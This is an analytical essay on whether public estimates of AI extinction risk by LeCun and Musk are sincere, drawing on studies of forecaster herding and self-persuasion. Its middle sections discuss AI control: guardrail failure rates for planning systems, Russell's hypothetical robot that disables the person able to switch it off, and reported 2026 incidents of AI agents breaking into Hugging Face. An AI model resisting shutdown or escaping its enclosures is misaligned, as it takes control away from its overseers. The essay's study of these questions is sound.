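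The biggest difference is that economists who exaggerate can hope events will prove them right and their rivals wrong within a year or so, while a contrarian on AI risk gets hardly any feedback. The contrarian's possible reward is immediate attention, so the climate study may be a better guide than the studies of economists, although it is weaker evidence about motives.

The exaggeration that economists have measured is also too small to explain how far LeCun is from his peers. The lists attribute to him an estimate of 0.01%, while the median among AI researchers surveyed in 2023 was 5%. If he had doubled his distance from that median in log-odds, as the growth forecasters doubled theirs from the prior, his real belief would be about 0.2%. With Zitzewitz's factor of 2.4, it would be about 0.4%, which is still less than a twelfth of the median. If Musk, who gives 10% to 20%, had doubled his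 distance from the median, his real belief would be about 7% to 10%. These figures are only illustrations, because nobody has shown that people exaggerate probabilities of extinction by the same factor as forecasts of earnings or growth. But if either man privately agrees with the typical researcher, he must be exaggerating much more than the forecasters economists have studied.

### Why the overshooting test fails for extinction

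The overshooting test would not work for estimates of extinction, even if someone could score them after the event, because it requires a quantity that forecasters can miss on either side. Company earnings can be higher or lower than an analyst's forecast, but extinction counts as 100% if it happens and 0% if it doesn't.

If humanity reaches 2100 safely, every estimate above zero will have been too high. Everyone above the consensus will have overshot and no one below it will have, so the test will give an average of exactly 50% however much anyone exaggerated. If humanity dies out, the results for the two groups will be reversed and the average will again be 50%.

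Adding other yes-or-no questions would not help. Suppose honest, well-informed forecasters give above-consensus probabilities to events that happen 30% of the time, and below-consensus probabilities to events that happen 10% of the time. Their above-consensus forecasts overshoot in the 70% of cases where the event doesn't happen, and their below-consensus forecasts overshoot in the 10% of cases where it does. Their score is the average of the two rates, 40%, so the test would wrongly indicate herding.

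For yes-or-no questions, researchers usually check calibration instead, meaning whether events that a forecaster gives a 10% chance happen about one time in ten. This check requires many similar events, so it can't be used for human extinction, which can happen only once.

*Herding in Probabilistic Forecasts* models experts who give a range of possible values with a probability for each. Those who herd choose ranges with similar centres and make them too wide. Excessive width is therefore another possible sign of herding, but it can't be checked for most p(doom) estimates, because people usually give a single number and don't say how firmly the evidence supports it.

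## What evidence would separate sincere from strategic dissent?

Nobody can score forecasts of extinction, so evidence about a contrarian's sincerity has to come from their behaviour. That behaviour is informative only if a sincere person and a strategic one would probably act differently.

### What a change of job can show

Continuing to dismiss AI risk after changing employers is stronger evidence of sincerity if the new job doesn't reward that view. Suppose 200 people who dismiss AI risk change employers, half of them sincere and half strategic. Sincere people sometimes change their minds for good reasons, so perhaps 90 of the 100 sincere people keep the view. If the new jobs also reward the view, perhaps 60 of the 100 strategic people keep it too. Then 90 of the 150 people who keep it are sincere, so keeping the view raises the probability of sincerity only from 50% to 60%. If the new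 jobs don't reward it, perhaps only 20 of the strategic people keep it, and the probability rises to 90 out of 110, or about 82%.

| New job | Probability of sincerity if the person keeps the view | If the person drops it |
|---|---|---|
| Also rewards the view | 60% | 20% |
| Gives no reward for it | 82% | 11% |

With these numbers, dropping the view counts against someone more than keeping it counts in their favour.

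People also choose jobs that suit their beliefs, so voluntary job changes, the most common kind, are the least informative. For the same reason, a match between a person's opinion and their income is only weak evidence of insincerity. If 80 of 100 sincere people and 95 of 100 strategic ones have jobs that reward their views, finding a match lowers the probability of sincerity only from 50% to 46%. A change the person didn't choose, such as their employer abandoning the product that their opinion helped to sell, is more informative.

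### Private statements and personal costs

A person who exaggerates for an audience should sound more moderate in private. In the extreme case, someone publicly disagrees with a view they privately accept. *Proposal of a Double Diamond Model of Social Response* (Nail, Di Domenico and MacDonald, 2013) calls this "paradoxical anti-compliance" and cites numerous examples. It seems to happen when an argument has persuaded people but they don't want to show it.

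Outsiders rarely hear private opinions, but they can sometimes observe how people who do hear them act. Hirshleifer, Shi and Wu (2024), in *Do Sell-Side Analysts Say “Buy” While Whispering “Sell”?*, looked for stock analysts who publicly recommended a share while fund managers connected to them were selling it. Those managers were more likely to vote for the same analysts in star-analyst competitions, apparently in return for better information. Among the shares the analysts recommended, those the voting managers bought also did better than those they sold. The analysts seem to have told the public one thing and their clients another, although they did so to serve the clients rather than to stand out.

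Someone who says the same thing in private as in public may still be dissenting strategically, because a person who wants colleagues' admiration has a reason to exaggerate to them too. A mismatch between the two is therefore stronger evidence of strategy than a match is of sincerity. Testifying under oath makes lying riskier, but it is still limited evidence of sincerity because a p(doom) is an opinion, and a court could hardly prove that a witness doesn't hold it unless emails or notes contradict the testimony.

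Willingness to lose money over a belief is often better evidence of sincerity than stating it. Someone who won an ordinary bet on extinction could never collect, but a loan can test the same belief. Someone who thinks that everyone has a 20% chance of being dead in ten years should be willing to take $100 now and repay $125, plus normal interest, if people are still around. The sum has to matter to the person, which makes this hard to arrange for a billionaire. Financial sacrifices can also bring benefits. Someone who resigns from a well-paid job loses income but gains attention if millions of people read about it.

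Economists have used personal spending to study beliefs in finance. Cheng, Raina and Xiong (2014), in *Wall Street and the Housing Bubble*, examined the home purchases and sales of managers whose firms turned mortgages into securities. Managers who knew in 2004 to 2006 that house prices were about to collapse should have sold their homes or avoided buying new ones. The average manager did neither, and some groups bought aggressively. They lost money like everyone else, according to Tuck School of Business' *What the Bankers Knew*. So a whole profession can sincerely hold a badly mistaken opinion that it profits from.

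### Other people's arguments and checkable predictions

If people who gain nothing from an opinion reach it by the same arguments as people who benefit from it, self-interest is not needed to explain why anyone holds it. A chip seller and a retired professor might both say that extinction is very unlikely, but the professor's agreement does little for the seller's credibility if their reasons have nothing in common. Even shared reasons wouldn't show that the seller is sincere, since people can repeat a good argument without believing it.

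A contrarian's reasons usually imply something about nearer events, such as what AI systems will be unable to do next year. A person who believes those reasons should be willing to predict such events, but attention-seekers also make bold predictions, because one success can make them famous. They have less reason to state clearly what would count as a miss and to admit it when one happens. A sincere person whose p(doom) does not change after a miss should be able to explain why.

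### When the consensus moves

Someone who wants to stand out has a reason to move their estimate when the consensus moves, so that the gap between them stays the same. Someone who simply reports a belief has no reason to preserve that gap.

Suppose the typical estimate among a group of experts rises from 5% to 20%. Before the rise, a sceptic in the group said 1% and a worried colleague said 20%. The table shows what each might say afterwards, with distance measured in log-odds.

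| What drives the speaker | Sceptic, who began at 1% | Worried colleague, who began at 20% |
|---|---|---|
| An unchanged belief, with no new evidence | 1% | 20% |
| An honest response to the evidence that moved the others | 4.6% | 54% |
| A wish to keep the same distance on the same side | 4.6% | 54% |
| A wish to keep the same distance by switching sides | No reason to switch | 5% |

The test fails when new evidence arrives at the same time, because the two middle rows are identical. An accident that was 4.75 times as likely in a doomed world as in a safe one would shift every honest person's log-odds equally. An observer could easily mistake that equal shift for an effort to keep the gap constant. New evidence has accompanied both big shifts in the AI debate. ChatGPT came out a few months before the alarm of 2023, and OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face two months before the alarm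 of September 2026.

Switching sides is much harder to explain as sincere. Evidence that worries everyone else shouldn't reassure someone who was already worried. Someone who stops worrying just as worry becomes popular, and can't point to a reason, is probably trying to stand apart from their peers. The sceptic has no such temptation, because he stands out more as the consensus moves away from him. We can therefore learn more from this test about Musk, whose peers moved towards his view, than about LeCun.

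A speaker who keeps the same position when others' views shift is probably not trying to stand apart, but could still be strategic. Someone with a commercial interest in one answer would also keep the same position, as would someone protecting their record, like Prendergast and Stole's manager. A small move towards the others doesn't count against a speaker's sincerity either, because respected colleagues who change their minds may know something the speaker doesn't.

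Researchers can hold the evidence constant by comparing statements from the same date. *Forecasting in a Polarized World* compares two analysts who cover the same company at the same time, only one of whom shares the chief executive's politics. It also compares one analyst's forecasts for companies whose chief executives support different parties. Analysts are more pessimistic and less accurate when a chief executive's politics differ from their own. A similar test for AI would compare what a speaker tells a frightened audience and a relaxed one in the same week. Any difference may still reflect sincere bias rather than strategy, since the analysts appear to have interpreted the executives' remarks through their own politics.

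Another approach is to predict what someone would say if they didn't know what others thought. *Incentives for Conformity and Anticonformity* (Dvorak, Fischbacher and Schmelz, 2023) did this with students who answered factual questions and chose between paintings. A student who preferred painting X to Y, and Y to Z, should also prefer X to Z. The researchers told each student which of X and Z the other two group members had chosen, then checked whether the student departed from the predicted choice. In some sessions, an evaluator would pick one group member to receive an extra €10, which gave students a possible reason to stand out.

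Across both experiments, which had 871 participants, the prospect of a reward made people conform less, but they rarely moved away from the majority to win it. They did so least on factual questions and most when designing colours. Standing out usually wasn't a good strategy, because evaluators mostly favoured people whose choices resembled their own. Moving away from the majority was also rare in Solomon Asch's 1950s experiments, in which actors gave wrong answers about the length of a line. Nail and colleagues report that it happened in only one of the 984 responses where it was possible. These results are a reason to start with some doubt that a dissenter on a factual question is trying to distance themselves from the majority, though students competing for €10 are not much like celebrities competing for public attention.

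The same method could help assess p(doom) estimates. Suppose a speaker says that AI has a 50% chance of surpassing humans by 2040, and a 20% chance of killing everyone if it does. Those estimates imply a p(doom) of at least 10%. If the same speaker publicly gave a p(doom) of 0.1%, that number would be either careless or for show.

A dissenter may also be conforming to a different group, like the teenager in Nail and colleagues' example who defies his parents to fit in with his friends. A scientist who defies other scientists may be agreeing with colleagues, investors or political allies, so an observer has to check whether the scientist's statements follow what those groups say.

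### People who come to believe what pays

All these tests assume that a strategic speaker knows the truth and says something else. But people can deceive themselves first. Von Hippel and Trivers (2011), in *The evolution and psychology of self-deception*, argue that humans evolved to deceive themselves because it helps them deceive others. A person who believes a falsehood doesn't show the signs of conscious lying and avoids the mental effort of keeping track of both the truth and the lie.

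Experiments support parts of this theory. *Persuasion and self persuasion* (2020) describes one in which people took an intelligence test and then bet on how well they had done, which gave them a financial reason to be accurate. Those who knew they could earn money by persuading others of their ability became more confident in it. Greater confidence also made people more persuasive, both in what they said and in how they behaved.

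Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele (2022), in *Self-Persuasion*, also found that debaters at international competitions came to believe factual claims that favoured their side and grew more confident in its position. The organisers assigned sides at random, so debaters couldn't choose one that suited their beliefs. The effect was smaller than in laboratory studies, but it persisted after an hour of hearing both sides' arguments and when the reward for accuracy was ten times larger.

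If arguing an assigned side can lead experienced debaters to persuade themselves within a competition, years of defending a company's position could plausibly have a stronger effect. Someone who has persuaded himself in this way will say the same thing in private and under oath, and may stake his own money on it. He is sincere, but he might have believed something else if he had worked elsewhere. Passing several tests therefore shows less than it seems to. Five independent results, each as informative as keeping a view in a new job that also rewards it, would raise the probability of sincerity from 50% to 88%. But the results aren't independent, and even a high probability of sincerity wouldn't show that the person formed the belief because of evidence about AI risk.

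### Is persistent disagreement itself dishonest?

Cowen and Hanson (2004), in *Are Disagreements Honest?*, make a broader argument that applies to everyone who knowingly keeps disagreeing about a fact. It starts from a theorem the mathematician Robert Aumann published in 1976. Suppose two people update their beliefs rationally and would believe the same thing if they had the same information. Suppose also that each knows the other's opinion, knows that the other knows theirs, and so on. Aumann proved that their opinions must then be identical.

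In Cowen and Hanson's example, John and Mary see a car speed away. John thinks it was an old tan Ford, and Mary thinks it was a newer brown Chevy. Both know that first impressions can be wrong, and neither should trust an impression more just because it is their own. If Mary has better eyesight, both should give her impression more weight. Their opinions should converge as they exchange them, and Mary should never be able to predict whether John's next estimate will be above or below the one she just gave.

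In real disputes, people can often predict how others will disagree. Anyone can predict, for example, that LeCun's next comment on extinction will be calmer than Hinton's last one. Cowen and Hanson think such disagreements usually persist because people assume, without much evidence, that they reason better than others. They cite a survey in which 94% of university professors thought they were better at their jobs than their average colleague. People readily criticise this sort of bias in others, so Cowen and Hanson call the resulting disagreements dishonest, meaning that people break the standards they hold others to. They don't mean that people lie, since they think most people believe most of what they say but deceive themselves about why they believe it.

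Dissent of this kind is still sincere. The argument counts against Hinton as well as LeCun, so it can't show that the contrarian is the dishonest one. A lone dissenter has more opposing opinions to consider than each member of the majority has, but those opinions count for less if the majority all learned from the same papers.

The main reply is that reasonable people can have different priors, in which case Aumann's theorem doesn't apply. Some theorists even treat priors like tastes, with none more rational than another. Cowen and Hanson object that almost any belief would then count as rational. They also argue that if you got your prior by chance, and could as easily have got your opponent's, you have little reason to prefer your own.

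A more moderate version of the reply works well for extinction risk. One researcher may start from the many technologies that people have learned to control, and another from the species that died out after a more intelligent one arrived. Neither comparison flatters the researcher who uses it, and the evidence has not settled which is better. Cowen and Hanson would probably say that the two should still ask why each finds one comparison more natural, and become less confident if the reason is how they happened to be trained. That seems right, but both could become less confident and still disagree.

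Disagreement can also persist because of an ordinary mistake. In the *Diverging Opinions* (2012) experiment, people used information properly when they saw it directly, but gave it too little weight when they had to infer it from other people's decisions, apparently because they were too sceptical of those decisions. If experts are similarly sceptical, those who exchange only their p(doom) estimates will learn less from one another than those who exchange the evidence behind them.

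### Does sincerity matter to listeners?

A strategic dissenter might still be useful if the arguments are good. Organisations often rely on this when they appoint a devil's advocate to argue against the prevailing view. The psychologist Charlan Nemeth tested whether a devil's advocate works as well as a real dissenter, and describes two experiments in *How to Make the Best Decisions* (Spirituality & Health, 2018).

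In Nemeth's first experiment, groups of four discussed by computer how much compensation an injured person should receive. Participants all favoured a low amount. They then read arguments for a high one, which they thought came from another member of the group. Everyone read the same arguments, but some believed that this person really held the view, and others that the experimenter had asked for a devil's advocate. People who faced apparently sincere dissent had more thoughts of their own and considered both sides, while those who faced a devil's advocate mostly thought of further reasons for their original view.

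The second experiment in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) compared real dissent with three kinds of devil's advocate. Participants knew that one agreed with the position she argued for and that another disagreed with it, but they didn't know what the third believed. They discussed a management problem and then suggested solutions. Only real dissent led them to produce more and better solutions. Even the devil's advocate known to agree with her position had no significant effect. Nemeth suggests that listeners respond differently to someone who is playing a role, partly because they can't hope to change her mind.

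However, the "real" dissenter in the second experiment worked for the experimenters and typed from a script. Participants were responding to the appearance of sincerity, so a strategic dissenter who hides the motive well should make people think just as hard as a sincere one. Mistaken suspicion could also do harm. If people react in public debate as they did in these experiments, convincing them that a contrarian is only playing a part will make them more attached to what they already believe, even if the contrarian is sincere.

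## Is Yann LeCun's dismissal of the risk sincere?

LeCun was dismissing fears of an AI takeover long before most people had heard of them. Soon after he took charge of Facebook's AI laboratory, Piatetsky (2014) asked him in *Part 2 of the Interview with Yann LeCun* whether AI would lead to a "singularity", a point after which machines improve beyond human understanding. He replied that intelligent machines were "clearly a matter of time". In a February 2016 Facebook post, which he labelled as not really serious and Muehlhauser (2016) reprinted in *Reply to LeCun on AI safety*, he wrote that an AI apocalypse was "extremely unlikely to happen" and a few decades away if it was possible at all. He wrote that it would take many stupid engineering mistakes at once, like building a car with a 1,000-horsepower engine and no brakes.

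His other early statements were similar. He told Quora users that an existential threat wasn't impossible, "but we would have to be very stupid to let that happen", according to City AM's *Facebook’s AI chief says intelligent machines are not a threat to humanity*. Castellanos (2017) quoted him in *Facebook AI Chief Yann LeCun Says Machines Are Decades Away* as saying that researchers were "still quite far" from artificial general intelligence. In *Don’t Fear the Terminator* (2019), LeCun and the neuroscientist Tony Zador argued that AI never had to evolve, so it lacks the survival instinct that makes animals want to dominate one another.

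His language became harsher once other people became alarmed. In Paris in June 2023 he called the idea that AI gravely threatens humanity "preposterously ridiculous" (Taylor, 2023, *Almost half of CEOs fear A.I. could destroy humanity*). In 2024 he told *The Wall Street Journal* that such fears were "complete B.S." In May 2026 he called them "extremely destructive" in an interview with Axios (*AI godfather Yann LeCun's blunt advice for the AI age*), and said some high-school students were depressed because they had read that AI would cause human extinction. In Forlini's interview of 1 October 2026, he said he wasn't worried "at all" about extinction. The headline applies the phrase "zero concerns" to extinction, but in the article it refers to the recent incidents of AI agents going rogue. On 12 October he told an audience in Seoul that an AI takeover was only science fiction and that, with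 proper safety standards, developing AI was safer than building jets, according to 박.

LeCun's conclusion has hardly changed in ten years, and neither have his comparisons, which used a car without brakes in 2016, a turbojet in 2023 and a jet in 2026. But he used to say plainly that catastrophe was possible, and now he rarely does. That change would fit someone who moves away from the consensus as it grows more alarmed, but it would also fit someone whose opinion hasn't changed and who has grown tired of the question. Newspapers are also more likely to print an insult than a careful answer on Quora. In September 2026 he said that doom was a lot less likely than nuclear war, which still leaves it possible.

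### Why he expects AI to stay under control

LeCun explains the technical basis of his view most fully in *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), a conversation with a Google executive. A language model learns to predict the next word. This works well because the number of words is limited, so the model can give each one a probability. Nobody can do the same for every possible next frame of a video, which contains far too much unpredictable detail. LeCun therefore thinks that predicting text, or predicting video pixel by pixel, won't teach a machine how the physical world behaves.

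LeCun wants to build systems with a world model, which predicts how an action the system is considering would change the current state of the world. In his design, the joint-embedding predictive architecture, one part of the network learns to summarise what it observes, leaving out details it can't predict, and another part predicts the next summary. Physicists do something similar when they calculate the pressure of a gas from its temperature without tracking individual molecules.

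A system with a world model can plan. It can try out sequences of actions in its model and choose the one whose predicted result best meets its objective. If s is the state of the world, a an action and f the world model, the system predicts

sₜ₊₁ = f(sₜ, aₜ)

for each step, and picks the actions that give the lowest cost C(sₙ) at the end. Its designers can add guardrails by telling it to discard any plan in which a predicted state breaks a safety rule.

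LeCun's main reason for thinking that engineers can make advanced AI safe is that an objective-driven system would check its plans against rules every time it acted. *AI pioneer sees Korea's role in developing world model* (Nam, 2026) reports that he asked in Seoul how anyone could be sure a system would act safely if it couldn't predict the consequences of its actions. According to a Chinese report of the event, he admitted that users can trick today's language models into ignoring their safety training, and that such training alone can hardly constrain them completely. He said that building an objective-driven system would not be simple, but that engineers could do it.

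He also thinks there will be time to solve it. He told Manyika that human-level AI still needs several conceptual breakthroughs, and that the problem is too hard for a few people working in secret to solve without the rest of the scientific community. If he is right, no company will suddenly acquire a machine that nobody else understands, and engineers will find and fix faults in weaker systems before they build stronger ones.

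LeCun is untroubled by the incidents of 2026 because he blames the people who set up the tests. He told Forlini that the incidents were "totally preventable" and that many AI laboratories lack a basic understanding of cybersecurity. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, likewise held OpenAI's management responsible for the attack on Hugging Face, and one of OpenAI's own safety researchers named poor security as a main reason that AI might do great harm. LeCun added in Seoul that AI may eventually favour defenders over hackers, because defenders have more resources and can share what they learn.

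### The replies

The computer scientist Stuart Russell challenged the argument in *Don't Fear the Terminator* in a 2019 Facebook debate with LeCun, which The Next Web covered in *Why Facebook's AI guru isn't scared of killer robots* (2019). Russell described a robot whose only reward comes from fetching coffee. If a person might switch it off, and it can disable that person first, its best plan includes doing so, because it can't fetch coffee once it is off. The robot would do this without a survival instinct or a wish to dominate, so the argument that AI would lack these drives doesn't rule out this danger.

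LeCun replied that people would have to be unbelievably stupid to build such a machine without safeguards, and that they could correct its objective whenever it misbehaved, as societies correct people's behaviour with laws. Russell pointed out that Facebook, LeCun's employer, had given its own platform the wrong objective, maximising clicks. LeCun answered that Facebook had noticed the side effects and changed the objective, which was how he expected things to work.

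Both men had a point, but they disagree about whether people will notice a bad objective while they can still change it. Bengio said in the same debate that as machines and organisations become more powerful, their mistakes do more damage and leave less time to react. LeCun's examples all come from technologies that people can correct after an accident, such as the turbojet, which engineers can redesign after one explodes.

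Russell's argument also applies more directly to the systems LeCun wants to build than to language models. A language model mostly imitates text, while LeCun's planner would search for the action that best achieves its objective. An imperfect guardrail is less effective against this kind of search. Suppose a planner compares 10,000 plans, of which 100 are harmful shortcuts that score better than any safe plan, and its guardrail catches each harmful plan 99% of the time. If the guardrail's failures are independent, there is a 63% chance that at least one harmful plan gets through, in which case the planner will choose a harmful one. A system that picked at random from the remaining plans would choose a harmful one only about once in 10,000 times. Bengio made a related point in 2019, warning that the parts of a network that learn to judge behaviour tend to be biased, so they make poor objectives.

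LeCun's own account of the 2026 incidents weakens another of his premises. In 2016 he thought a catastrophe very unlikely partly because it would require ridiculously bad design and no regard for safety. He now says that the enclosures at one of the world's leading laboratories were "horribly designed". The incidents were far from a machine taking over the world, and he could fairly say that engineers learn from small accidents. Still, he has now found a good deal of the kind of carelessness he thought a catastrophe would require.

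Hinton and Bengio doubt that people will have as much time as LeCun expects. According to Michael I. Jordan's summary to Cerf, Hinton thinks that people can copy a digital mind as often as they like and combine what the copies learn, so that its abilities grow exponentially. Jordan finds none of these steps credible. In 2023 Hinton said it was "not inconceivable" that AI would wipe out humanity (Digital Trends, *AI pioneer says fears of existential threat are overblown*). Bengio has become more worried since then. In September 2026 he said that humanity was losing control of AI, named autonomous agents as the central threat and called for guardrails like those on nuclear weapons (The Korea Times, *'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio*, 2026).

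### Meta, then AMI Labs

LeCun worked for Facebook, later Meta, until late 2025. From 2023 Meta published the weights of its Llama language models (the numbers that make up a trained model), so anyone could download and alter them and Meta could not take them back. Publishing them would be very hard to defend if advanced AI might kill everyone. LeCun's dismissal of the risk therefore suited his employer, and so did his remark in Paris in 2023 that it would be a mistake to keep research "under lock and key". PC Gamer's *Will AI grow so powerful it can threaten us* described his "complete B.S." remark as the attitude to expect from any company so heavily invested in AI.

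He then founded AMI Labs, where he is executive chairman. The company had raised more than $1 billion by April 2026, according to Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026). Its investors are betting that language models will fall short of human intelligence and that world models can do better. LeCun said at Brown that the industry's expectation that language models would reach human-level intelligence was "complete BS". In July, he called language models a dead end at a technology conference, according to Dina's *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (2026). He also advises Project Tapestry, which aims to train a large AI model on data that stays with the countries and companies that own it.

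AMI Labs clearly gains if people believe that language models are a dead end. It is less clear which beliefs about extinction would help the company. A law slowing all advanced AI would hurt it, but one restricting only language models would hurt its rivals. LeCun could probably help his business most by saying that language models will kill us and world models won't. At Brown he said something slightly like this, that it "might be dangerous" for agents to act without being able to predict the consequences, which is a good argument for buying his kind of system. But he has never turned it into a claim about extinction, although such claims would have found a very receptive audience in September 2026.

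### What his career shows about his sincerity

LeCun's move from Meta to AMI Labs is weak evidence of whether he believes what he says about extinction. He chose the new job, and dismissing the risk was useful in both jobs, though probably less so in the second. With the illustrative numbers given earlier, the probability that a view is sincere rises only from 50% to 60% when someone keeps it in a new job that also rewards it.

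The move is better evidence of his opinion of language models. He was already arguing in public that they wouldn't lead to human-level AI while Meta was spending heavily on Llama, when that opinion didn't help his employer. As a Turing laureate, he could also have raised plenty of money for a language-model company if money were all he wanted. He very probably believes that language models are a dead end, and much of his calm about the near future follows from that.

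LeCun's statements from before 2020 are better evidence of whether he is sincere about extinction risk. In 2016 few politicians were thinking of restricting AI, so his dismissals had little commercial value. They didn't make him stand out either, since few researchers expressed alarm in public. An AI scientist looking for attention would have done better to warn people, as Musk was doing. LeCun became a contrarian mainly because Hinton, Bengio and others changed their minds, so a wish to differ from them can't explain why he took up his view.

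This evidence has two weaknesses. All the statements date from after LeCun joined Facebook, so they don't show what he would have said without an employer that develops AI. And the longer someone has defended a position in public, the more embarrassing it is to give up. He could be protecting his record, like the manager in Prendergast and Stole's model who won't change an investment, or he could have sincerely persuaded himself through years of arguing one side.

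LeCun's record is better evidence that he thinks the risk is low than of how low he thinks it is. He is unlikely to have hidden fears like Hinton's for a decade, but he could easily put the risk at 0.5% in private and say "preposterously ridiculous" because he enjoys an argument. Private messages or a private forecast might settle this, but none has become public.

### How his predictions have turned out

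LeCun's predictions about language models are easier to check, and several have failed. In a podcast interview in January 2022 he said that no text explains that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table, so even a vastly larger language model would never learn it. By 2023 language models answered such questions correctly.

In talks in 2023 he gave a mathematical argument that language models couldn't be reliable. If each word has a probability e of taking the answer irretrievably off course, the probability that an answer of n words is correct is

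P = (1 − e)ⁿ.

Even if the chance of an error in each word is only 0.1%, a 1,000-word answer has a 37% chance of being correct, and a 10,000-word answer has less than a 0.01% chance. The arithmetic is right, but it assumes that models never recover from an error. Models have since learned to check their work, go back and try again. Their gold-medal results at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 required long proofs, which a single uncorrected mistake can ruin.

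LeCun's response, which he gave to Manyika, is that systems that produce many candidate answers and select the best are "no longer pure LLMs" (large language models), because selecting among candidates is a primitive form of search. He deserves some credit, since he had long said that intelligent machines would need to search. But he also said they should search among abstract representations, not words, and systems that search among words have done far better than he led people to expect. His claim about pure LLMs also becomes impossible to refute if every model that overcomes a limitation stops counting as pure.

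| Date | Claim | Outcome by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| January 2022 | Text will never teach a model that objects move with the table they stand on | Wrong by 2023 |
| 2023 | Errors make long answers from language models hopelessly unreliable | Wrong in mathematics and programming |
| April 2026 | AI is "completely helpless" in the physical world | Robots remain far behind people |
| April 2026 | AI will not match human intelligence within five years | Open until 2031 |
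| May 2026 | AI is "still not very good at reasoning" | By October he accepted that it could prove theorems |

The May claim was already out of date when he made it, ten months after the Olympiad result. Five months later, in Seoul, he said that AI could prove theorems and pass professional exams (Jo, 2026, *Yann LeCun sees Korea edge in AI’s shift to physical world*). According to 박, he said that today's AI only reproduces what people already know, except in mathematics and software. So he has revised his view of what language models can do, though he didn't present it as a correction. According to Nam, he told the audience that language models do well in coding and mathematics because these involve predictable sequences. That may be true, but he would have been more convincing if he had said so before the models succeeded.

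LeCun greatly underestimated AI's progress in mathematics, but he was right to expect slow progress on physical tasks such as housework. In October 2026, there was still no robot that could do what an untrained ten-year-old can, and no car that could drive itself everywhere.

His timetable has also shortened. In 2017 he thought human-level AI was decades away. In the 2019 debate he said that until someone had the beginnings of a design for autonomous, intelligent machines, "we are arguing about the sex of angels". At Brown in April 2026 he said that in the best case, researchers might be convinced within five years that they were on a good path to human-level AI. He runs a company that says it has such a design, so by his 2019 standard, arguing about safety is no longer pointless. He hasn't softened his dismissal of extinction risk to match, or explained why a nearer date makes no difference.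 The most likely reason is that he trusts his guardrails, which nobody has yet tested on a system as capable as a person.

LeCun predicted at Brown that nobody would build a machine as intelligent as a person before April 2031. If somebody does, his mistake will be obvious. Someone who cared only about seeming right would have avoided that risk, so his willingness to take it is modest evidence that he is sincere.

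### Sceptics with other interests

Jordan is the most useful comparison, because he reaches much the same conclusion as LeCun without a world-model company to promote. He works full-time at Inria, a French public research institute, though he has a professional interest of his own, having argued for years that people should treat AI as an economic and social matter. He told Cerf that the attack on Hugging Face came above all from "bad engineering practices", and that chemical engineers would never let explosions happen just to see how bad they could get. This is very close to LeCun's complaint about leaky enclosures.

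Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, the Princeton computer scientists who write *AI as Normal Technology*, agree with LeCun less than they may seem to. Their essay on existential risk probabilities argues that such estimates are too unreliable to guide policy. This objection applies equally to Hinton's 10% to 20% and to the 0.01% attributed to LeCun in the lists. It therefore gives readers reason to distrust confident warnings without supporting LeCun's confidence.

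Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, has criticised language models for at least as long as LeCun has, and also thinks they lack a proper understanding of the world. Yet he signed the March 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in developing more powerful AI. People can evidently draw opposite conclusions from the same premise. A machine that doesn't understand what it is doing may be too limited to take over the world, or unfit to control anything important.

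Huang adds the least support because he and LeCun both gain if the public stays calm about AI, even though Huang, as a chip seller, has the opposite interest in whether language models succeed.

The comparison suggests that LeCun's interests aren't needed to explain why he thinks the risk is low, though they may help explain why he sounds so certain. By contrast, Jordan, who dislikes the discussion of superintelligence, told Cerf that the idea was "not absurd", only science fiction, and that society sometimes needs to talk about far-fetched things.

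### His accusations against others

LeCun readily questions other people's motives. In May 2026 he told Axios not to listen to the heads of AI companies, because they have a "vested interest" in making their own products sound powerful. He recommended listening to economists about jobs instead, advice that *An AI ‘godfather’ says CEOs hyping job loss are ‘extremely destructive’* (Angelo, 2026) also reported. In October he told Forlini that many people in AI safety "usually have an agenda to push", meaning effective altruism, and that the movement's followers in AI labs suffer from "paranoia". He called Amodei "deluded" and pointed out that Amodei's sister, Anthropic's president, is married to a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, a foundation close to the movement. Amodei denies being an effective altruist, and Anthropic says its employees hold a range of views.

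By the same standard, nobody should listen to LeCun either. His company has as much interest in criticizing language models as Anthropic has in praising them. He has also long been open about his agenda of keeping AI research public. He told Manyika that a company could reasonably keep more of its research secret for safety reasons as it got closer to a product, but that secrecy would slow the company down.

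If having money at stake disqualified people from the debate, most of LeCun's opponents would be excluded too, and few people who understand the technology would be left. Bengio's non-profit, LawZero, which tries to build trustworthy AI, has received 300 million Canadian dollars from the governments of Canada and Germany, according to The Korea Times. Those governments might have given less if Bengio had agreed with LeCun.

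LeCun's accusations are also hard to reconcile. In May he suggested that executives exaggerate what AI can do because it helps them sell it. In October he told Forlini that Amodei's and Altman's warnings that AI could kill us all are "the worst marketing campaign you can possibly imagine". The two statements don't quite contradict each other, because an executive could exaggerate AI's power to sell it and still harm the business by talking about death. But if the warnings are such bad marketing, the wish to sell more AI doesn't explain them well. LeCun also describes Amodei as deluded, which is an accusation of error rather than insincerity, since a deluded man believes what he says.

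## Is Elon Musk's warning sincere?

Musk has warned about AI in public for about as long as LeCun has dismissed the danger. At the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in October 2014, he compared developing AI to summoning a demon. *'With artificial intelligence, we are summoning the demon'* (Afifi-Sabet, 2026) presented the remark as a quote of the day almost twelve years later. In 2017 he asked American state governors to regulate AI before it did serious harm. In March 2023 he signed the same open letter as Gary Marcus, calling for a six-month pause. He had already registered his own AI company, xAI, in Nevada about two weeks before the letter appeared, and he announced it that July.

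Musk told Tucker Carlson of Fox News in April 2023 that AI had the potential for "civilization destruction", and that the probability, however small one thought it, was "non-trivial", according to Saudi Gazette's *Elon Musk warns AI could cause ‘civilization destruction’* (2023). He first gave a number a year later, repeating Hinton's 10% or 20%. In early 2025 he told the podcaster Joe Rogan that there was "only a 20% chance of annihilation".

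On 23 September 2026, Musk told China's state broadcaster, CCTV, that he put the chance of a prosperous future at 90% and that people should not ignore the 10% risk of "being replaced", according to the transcript in *央视财经专访埃隆·马斯克* (2026). On 1 December, he told the American magazine *Tablet* that a superintelligence might go out of control and destroy all or nearly all of humanity. He gave no number, saying only that the chance was not zero, as Sina's *马斯克：AI失控毁灭人类，可能性并非为零* (2026) reported.

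The quotations from both interviews are translated from Chinese, so Musk's original English wording may have differed slightly. "Being replaced" is also vaguer than being killed. But in July he had told *The Economist* that people would probably not be in charge in ten years, so he must have meant something worse than losing control when he gave a 10% risk.

| Date | What he said about the danger | His position at the time |
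|---|---|---|
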